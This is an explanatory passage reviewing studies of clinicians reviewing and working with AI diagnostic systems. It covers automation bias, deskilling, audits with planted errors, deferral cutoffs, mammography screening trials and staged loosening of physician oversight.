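More recent work has not overturned this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies published by June 2025. Combining results from two of them, they estimated that language models raised clinicians' scores for diagnosis and management by about 5 percentage points, but that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model. *AI Consilium* describes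 the same pattern in a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians who consulted the AI, either before or after forming an opinion, did better than those with conventional resources, but did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

### Results that favor review

Review does sometimes work. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step for the radiologists, it was wrong in 20% of cases. They rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses and only about 9% of its right ones. If they had replaced every rejected wrong diagnosis with the right one, errors would have fallen from 20 per 100 cases to about 13, made up of about 6 wrong diagnoses they accepted and 7 right ones they rejected. The real improvement was probably smaller, because radiologists who reject a wrong diagnosis don't always find the right one. But when a system is wrong this often, reviewers have many errors to catch, so review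 can reduce errors overall even if they reject a few right answers.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial that was also reassuring. Pathologists read cases with and without help from an AI called PulmoFoundation, and their accuracy improved with it. They lost accuracy in only 32 observations (0.6%), and in 12 of those they had adopted a wrong suggestion from the AI.

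These percentages use all observations as the denominator, so they don't show how often pathologists failed to catch the AI's errors. Pathologists adopted one in five of those errors if the AI was wrong 60 times, but most of them if it was wrong 15 times. To interpret a small figure for automation bias, a buyer needs to know how many wrong outputs the clinicians had a chance to catch.

Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which researchers checked whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. They trained a program to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and it did little better than chance. The program would easily have detected wholesale copying, but it could miss a physician who accepted one serious error and otherwise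 wrote her notes as usual.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. Even in this more realistic setting, physicians showed some sign of over-relying on the AI.

### Confidence is not a substitute

Relying on clinicians' own reports of whether a system helps them is unsafe, as Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) show in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. Their system, AICare, charts a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and writes a short recommendation. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians assessed cases with and without it.

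With AICare, the clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy was about the same. The study had 16 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, a hospital that asked only about confidence would have concluded that the system was a success.

Senior clinicians using AICare looked into the underlying data more and took slightly longer, often trying to find fault with the system's reasoning. Junior clinicians explored less and used the output to organize their own analysis. A log of which charts a reviewer opens may therefore be a useful early sign of how closely she is checking, but not of whether she catches the system's errors.

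### Loss of skill

A reviewer can catch a misread test only if she can still read the test herself. Regular use of AI might weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

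Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

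The detection rate was 25.3% in examinations with the software on, compared with 22.4% on days without it and 28.4% before it arrived. The software therefore seems to help only when the 22.4% rate is the baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group had already come to depend on it.

The study is observational, so other changes between the two periods may explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centers used the free capacity to see patients on their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do most of the looking.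 The patients also differed between the two periods, though the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Detection fell most at the two centers that had started highest, which can happen by chance alone. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether patients were randomly assigned to have the software after its introduction. The detection rates were also well below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to US doctors. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomized trials in which detection was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without. Finding out whether loss of skill accounts for any of that gap would require a closer look at each trial.

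Other researchers have since followed doctors for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. They found no decline in doctors' performance without the software, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to learn faster. Their study is longer and larger than the Polish one but also observational. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry rather than an established effect. The software could plausibly cause it, because an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors' eyes moved less over the image when the software was marking polyps. A hospital can check for loss of skill by having clinicians read some tests without AI every few months and comparing the results over time.

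### Conditions that make review work

These results suggest that review is most useful when the system is wrong fairly often and the reviewer is at least as good as the system at the task. As systems improve, reviewing every output becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. Directing the reviewer to the outputs most likely to be wrong then gives her more errors to correct and fewer right answers to change by mistake. The traffic lights in the Pakistani trial are one way to do this. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, suggest others, such as reviewing outputs that change when the model runs again, cite sources that do not support them, or concern rare or severe illness.

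A reviewer cannot correct an error that she would have made herself. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which only the clinicians are wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinicians would therefore have avoided 60 of the model's 75 errors, so they could catch at most 80% of them, even without automation bias. The equivalent maximum in the dermatology study was about 52%. This maximum can differ greatly between two systems with the same accuracy, so a hospital may do better to buy the one whose mistakes its own clinicians would notice.

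If the clinicians' and the model's errors in the example were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases instead of 15. Some overlap is normal, because some cases are difficult for both clinicians and models. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammogram study in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

They propose that hospitals reject a model if shared errors exceed a limit, such as 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. This test is too strict for most hospitals. They calculate that a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. The ceiling on the catch rate is easier to estimate. If the estimate is 60 out of 75 (80%), the true ceiling is probably between about 70% and 87%.

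To catch an error, a physician needs something to check the system's output against. She can compare "ST elevation in V2 and V3" with the tracing, but if a warning comes from a pattern nobody can see, her override is little more than a guess. Citations and explanations help only if she can tell whether they support the answer, which the dermatologists often could not do. She also needs time to look, and she needs to form her own judgment before she sees the output.

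### Auditing reviewers with planted errors

A hospital can measure how often its clinicians catch the system's errors by including known errors in the results they review. Airport security uses a similar method. Software adds images of weapons to the scans of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. The hospital cannot take its catch rate from a trial, because its system, staff and patients differ from the trial's.

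Amoei and colleagues recommend starting before the system is used. Clinicians diagnose a set of the hospital's past cases without help, the model diagnoses the same cases, and experts score both. This shows the largest share of the model's errors that the clinicians could be expected to catch. The clinicians then repeat the exercise while seeing the model's output, which shows how close they come to that maximum. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published even the first comparison for a language model.

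Once the system is in use, an audit for the ECG program might work like this:

1. **Choose past cases with a settled diagnosis.** For a suspected heart attack, that could mean an angiogram or repeated troponin tests, with a standard that does not depend on the reviewer or the system.
2. **Collect outputs that the system really got wrong.** If there are too few, alter some right outputs and label them as altered. Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the hospital should report the two catch rates separately.
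3. **Mix them into the normal queue at a low rate.** In the Pakistani trials, half of the recommendations were flawed. A reviewer who meets an error in every second case may become more alert than one who meets it once a week.
4. **Keep the test away from patient care.** The cases should sit in test records that cannot trigger treatment, and the screen should reveal the planted error as soon as the reviewer has answered.
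5. **Save the reviewer's final answer.** Recording only that she clicked "disagree" would count a wrong replacement as a catch.

Planted errors measure only the catch rate. To measure the spoil rate, an independent clinician can examine the real outputs that reviewers overrode and decide which of those outputs were correct. The clinician should also examine a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, to estimate how many outputs were correct in total and how many errors reviewers missed.

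A department can estimate how often reviewers catch errors by planting a modest number of them, but a handful is too few. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 31% to 50%. A department that plants two errors a week will have about 100 in a year. Rare harms take longer to measure. Amoei and colleagues note that if a serious harm occurs in 1% of cases, an audit needs about 1,000 cases to find even ten examples on average.

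The results are more useful when the hospital breaks them down by kind of error. Reviewers may catch most false alarms, because the system displays a finding they can check, but miss most false reassurances, where there is no finding to question. They may also do worse at night or near the end of a shift. The hospital should tell staff that audits take place and not punish individuals for missed errors, since people who fear punishment may start overriding more correct answers to be safe.

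A new audit is needed after every significant update to the system. An update can make the system more accurate overall while concentrating its remaining errors in cases that clinicians also find hard. The catch rate would then fall even though the reviewers had not changed.

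## Dividing the work between clinician and system

An audit with planted errors tests reviewers under one arrangement, in which the system gives an answer and a clinician checks it. A hospital can also change the arrangement, for example by having the clinician commit to a diagnosis before seeing the output, or by not sending the clinician cases that are easy for the system.

### Who goes first

If the clinician goes first with the man who has chest pain, she writes down her diagnoses and next steps, opens the system's output, and then keeps or changes what she wrote. If the system goes first, its output is already on the screen when she starts. A reading-based system always needs her reading of the ECG first, but she can give her diagnosis before or after the system gives its own.

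Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyze each case on its own, then set its diagnoses beside the physician's and comment on each.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
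| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (plausible range 1.1 to 16). The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so part of their gain may come from looking at the case twice.

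These results slightly favor letting the system go first, but this AI was usually right. When advice is good, anything that makes physicians follow it more closely raises their scores. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, and the automation bias trials show how much following bad advice can worsen physicians' performance.

The trial also revealed a problem with letting the physician go first. Physicians who did so pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and those answers sometimes influenced GPT-4's analysis, which was supposed to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. Lopez and colleagues used data from the same trial to look for content steering outside their simulations.

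A hospital that wants two independent opinions needs the physician to answer first and the model to analyze the case without access to her answer. The software can do this with the independent analysis already recommended as a remedy for steering.

The message the software shows when a physician disagrees with the AI may also matter. In Liu and Wu (2026), *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 96 physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's answers and could then revise their own. Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% for those who got no reminder. Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no difference (59.6%). Telling them that they shared it equally with the AI's developers may have made them less accurate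 (49.6%), and it clearly made their confidence a poorer match for their accuracy.

So making the clinician legally responsible does not by itself make her a better reviewer. A prompt at the moment of disagreement is easy to try, but each group in the experiment had only 24 physicians, and people may learn to click past the prompt. It also does not catch errors that the physician and the AI share, because a physician who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case.

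### Working on the case together

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared serial work, in which the physician answers before seeing the AI's opinion, with concurrent work, in which the physician sees it from the start. The AI system, PULSE, combines a medical language model with a search of the scientific literature. On 82 difficult cases of hormone disease, PULSE alone ranked the right diagnosis first in 57%, compared with 66% for a senior specialist and averages of 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents.

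Five junior specialists worked serially. After seeing PULSE's output, they corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their initial errors and ended up getting 48% to 56% of cases right. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked concurrently. These specialists got 45% to 60% of cases right, and the residents got 49% to 62%.

Neither way of working was clearly more accurate, but physicians in the serial group followed PULSE more closely. In that group, only one of the two, the physician or PULSE, was right in 6% to 15% of cases, compared with 12% to 37% in the concurrent group. No physician in the serial group scored higher than PULSE, but the best in the concurrent group did.

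This is surprising, because the usual reason for asking a clinician to answer first is to keep her judgment independent. The software can save her independent first answer, but her final answer may still be close to the machine's. The finding needs a larger test. The groups were tiny, the researchers did not assign physicians to them at random, and the serial physicians saw every case twice.

In practice, many physicians will have a chat window and use it when they like. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomized study in which 101 US physicians managed cases with no AI, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they chose. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Some didn't use AI even when they could, and those who did scored higher still. This last comparison is weaker evidence because physicians who choose to consult an AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

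### Letting the system sort the cases

In every arrangement so far, a clinician works on every case. The best evidence for changing that comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Lund University explains that in a trial called MASAI, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

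*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which included nearly 106,000 women. The figures for cancers found and for workload come from an earlier analysis, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarizes.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
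|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those found between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the most important result in the table, because a program can find more cancers at screening and still miss the dangerous ones. The effect of AI on interval cancers could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's preset limit was a 20% increase, so it shows that the new arrangement is not much worse on this measure and may be better.

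A radiologist looked at every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that software can read them unsupervised. The software both sorted and marked the mammograms, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. The saving in work came from dropping second readings, so a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram would not save work this way, though it might still find more cancers. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study of single reading, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the software's help and 5.01 without it.

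*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a discussion meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist and the AI together found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. This arrangement avoids automation bias during the first reading, but not at the meeting.

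A Spanish trial, AITIC, went further and had no radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated as low risk. Radiologists read only about a third of the total, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut National du Cancer, reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, the share of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8%, and the trial could not show that this increase was within its limit. Both increases occurred with ordinary digital mammograms but not with three-dimensional ones.

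Detection figures cannot show how many cancers were in the mammograms that nobody read; finding out requires following those women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives a sense of the risk. With the software version used in MASAI, about 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored below 10. One radiologist still had a chance to find such cancers in MASAI, so a program that skips human reading needs a much lower cutoff than one that skips only the second reader.

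### Where to put the cutoff

A simple algorithm for deferral, the handing of a case to a clinician, compares what each choice would cost on average. Suppose software reads a test and gives the patient a probability *p* of disease. Let one reading by a clinician cost 1 unit, a false alarm 10 and a missed case 100. The clinician's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so she makes the wrong call in 10% of cases. The average costs are:

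- System answers "no disease": 100*p*
- System answers "disease": 10(1 − *p*)
- System defers: 1 + 0.10 × 100*p* + 0.10 × 10(1 − *p*) = 2 + 9*p*

For three patients, this gives:

| Probability of disease | "No disease" | "Disease" | Defer | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 9.9 | 2.1 | Answer "no disease" |
| 10% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 2.9 | Defer |
| 60% | 60.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 | Answer "disease" |

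With these costs, the system should clear patients below 2.2%, flag those above 42% and defer everyone in between to a clinician. The lower cutoff is so low because a missed case costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If clinicians are busy and a reading costs 3 units instead of 1, the deferral range shrinks to 4.4% to 32%. A hospital can debate these costs openly, but not if a vendor has built them into the software.

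The calculation fails if the system's probabilities are wrong. The language models in RadLE 2.0 were overconfident, and an overconfident system keeps cases it should hand over. The example also assumes that the clinician is equally accurate on every case, but cases that are hard for the system are often hard for her too. A better algorithm uses past cases to estimate how accurate the system and the clinician each are on each kind of case.

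CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in 2023, is an early medical example. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it uses the confidence score from an existing image-reading model to decide whether to accept that model's answer or send the image to a clinician. In tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis, CoDoC gave fewer false alarms than clinicians working without AI and needed fewer human readings.

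Verboom and colleagues tested a similar idea on 41,469 old Dutch mammograms. The ASCO Post reports that their model gave both a probability of cancer and a measure of its certainty. When the model was certain, its decision stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram. This reduced radiologists' workload by 38%, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025), while cancer detection and recalls stayed about the same. These results were calculated from past readings, so they don't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that every mammogram reaching them was difficult.

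Deferring some cases from the AI to a clinician does not always improve accuracy. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with AI 92.3%. An algorithm that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was also right 92.0% of the time. Adding a third choice, a radiologist with the AI's help, raised accuracy to 97.5%, and radiologists handled 38% of the decisions.

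The algorithm did equally well when it was given only the type of abnormality, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from assigning each type of abnormality to whoever reads it best, and a hospital could do that with a fixed rule. But the dataset was small, and the study pooled several radiologists' readings into one average reader, so the best rule for a particular radiologist could be different.

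### Should clinicians and AI have separate roles?

Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI laboratory at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that clinicians and AI should have separate roles instead of working on every case together. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk in which Rajpurkar presented the evidence. In a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure. Its output still did not help them on average, because they gave it too little weight.

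The AI's output helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. He also warns that giving everyone the same AI can help some physicians and harm others without either effect showing in the average.

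Other researchers want closer teamwork, although they are not replying directly to Rajpurkar and Topol. Rahmim and colleagues accept that pairs of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two. They attribute this to how the pairs work together and expect a physician to do better if she can question the system than if she can only accept or override a finished answer. *Beyond autonomy* also calls for AI "teammates" and dismisses fully autonomous medical AI as a fantasy. It points out that an impressive early test of Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, involved typed conversations and no real patients.

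The disagreement depends largely on whether clinicians can learn to tell when the AI is right. If they can, working on the same case combines the strengths of both. So far they have mostly done this poorly, and even with the interface that Everett and colleagues designed for collaboration, physicians did no better than the AI alone. That supports separate roles, at least for a narrow task like screening, where a hospital can use thousands of similar cases and later follow-up to check whether the AI's confidence is justified.

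There is no comparable evidence that the AI can identify which cases it can handle when patients have vague symptoms and several illnesses. Separating cases between the AI and clinicians also means that no clinician reviews the ones where the AI is confident and wrong, a risk that average accuracy can hide.

### The system takes the history and a physician approves

Another way to divide the work is by task. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE called g-AMIE that interviews patients but must not give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It works as follows:

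1. g-AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and history in a text chat. A second program checks each reply for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary.
2. g-AMIE summarizes the history and lets the patient correct it.
3. It writes a note with the findings, possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits what she wants, and either approves the message or arranges to follow up with the patient herself.

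The physician can do the last step hours later, so she does not have to be present for the interview. In 60 scenarios with actors, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7%, compared with 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same rules and 53.3% for early-career physicians. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working. Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier study.

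The physicians approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but independent evaluators judged the supervising physician's decision appropriate in only half of them. When they judged it inappropriate, the usual reason was that the physician had not edited the notes properly. The physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the evaluators and the supervisors may have wanted different things from a note, and some edits only made it shorter. Even so, a high approval rate is no better evidence of safety than a low override rate.

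g-AMIE has taken over the input role, and this creates a familiar weakness. In one scenario, its note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then used the absence of that pain to argue against gallbladder inflammation. The argument looks sound to anyone who reads only the note. The physician could find the error in the transcript, but if g-AMIE never asks about a symptom, the transcript will not contain it either. In these scenarios it covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed, more than either group of clinicians did.

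### Loosening oversight in stages

A hospital can begin by having a physician oversee everything the system does, then relax that oversight as evidence accumulates.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, started with the strictest supervision. AMIE interviewed 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments in Boston while a physician watched each chat live, ready to interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress. No physician had to stop a chat. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. The study left out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so its results do not justify relaxing supervision for those patients. Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole conversation, which makes it impractical to continue for long.

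To see how the later stages might work, suppose an AI prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. A diagnostic system could follow the same sequence but should not use the same numbers, because a missed heart attack is much harder to put right than a poor choice of acne cream.

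As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3/*n*. That limit is 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500, assuming that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. A hospital should measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before it treats their approval as proof that the system is safe.

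Checking a sample of the system's cases can reveal a general decline in its accuracy over time, but it is not enough to protect individual patients. If the system handles 400 patients a week and a physician checks 20, she sees on average one in 20 of its errors, however careful she is. The sample should include extra cases of the kinds where an error would do most harm.

The number of cases alone is a poor reason to move to the next stage. These are more useful conditions:

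| Before the hospital allows | It should have |
|---|---|
| Live supervision with real patients | Good results on its own past cases, and written rules for when to stop |
| Approval of each output without watching live | No serious harm in supervised use, and a measured catch rate for the reviewers |
| Review after the fact | A serious-error rate low enough even at the top of its plausible range, and time to correct an error before it does harm |
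| Checks on a sample | Confirmed diagnoses for earlier patients, broken down by type of patient and illness |
| No human reading of some cases | A randomized trial that follows the patients whose tests nobody read |

A trial can include checkpoints of this kind. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in MASAI, which found that cancer detection had not fallen with AI support.

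The hospital also needs a rule for returning to stricter oversight, and a software update should trigger it. When researchers compared two versions of the mammogram software, 87.1% of screen-detected cancers scored 10 on the MASAI version and 93.5% did on a newer one. The update was an improvement, but it slightly changed what a given score meant, so a hospital would have to check whether its old cutoff was still safe.
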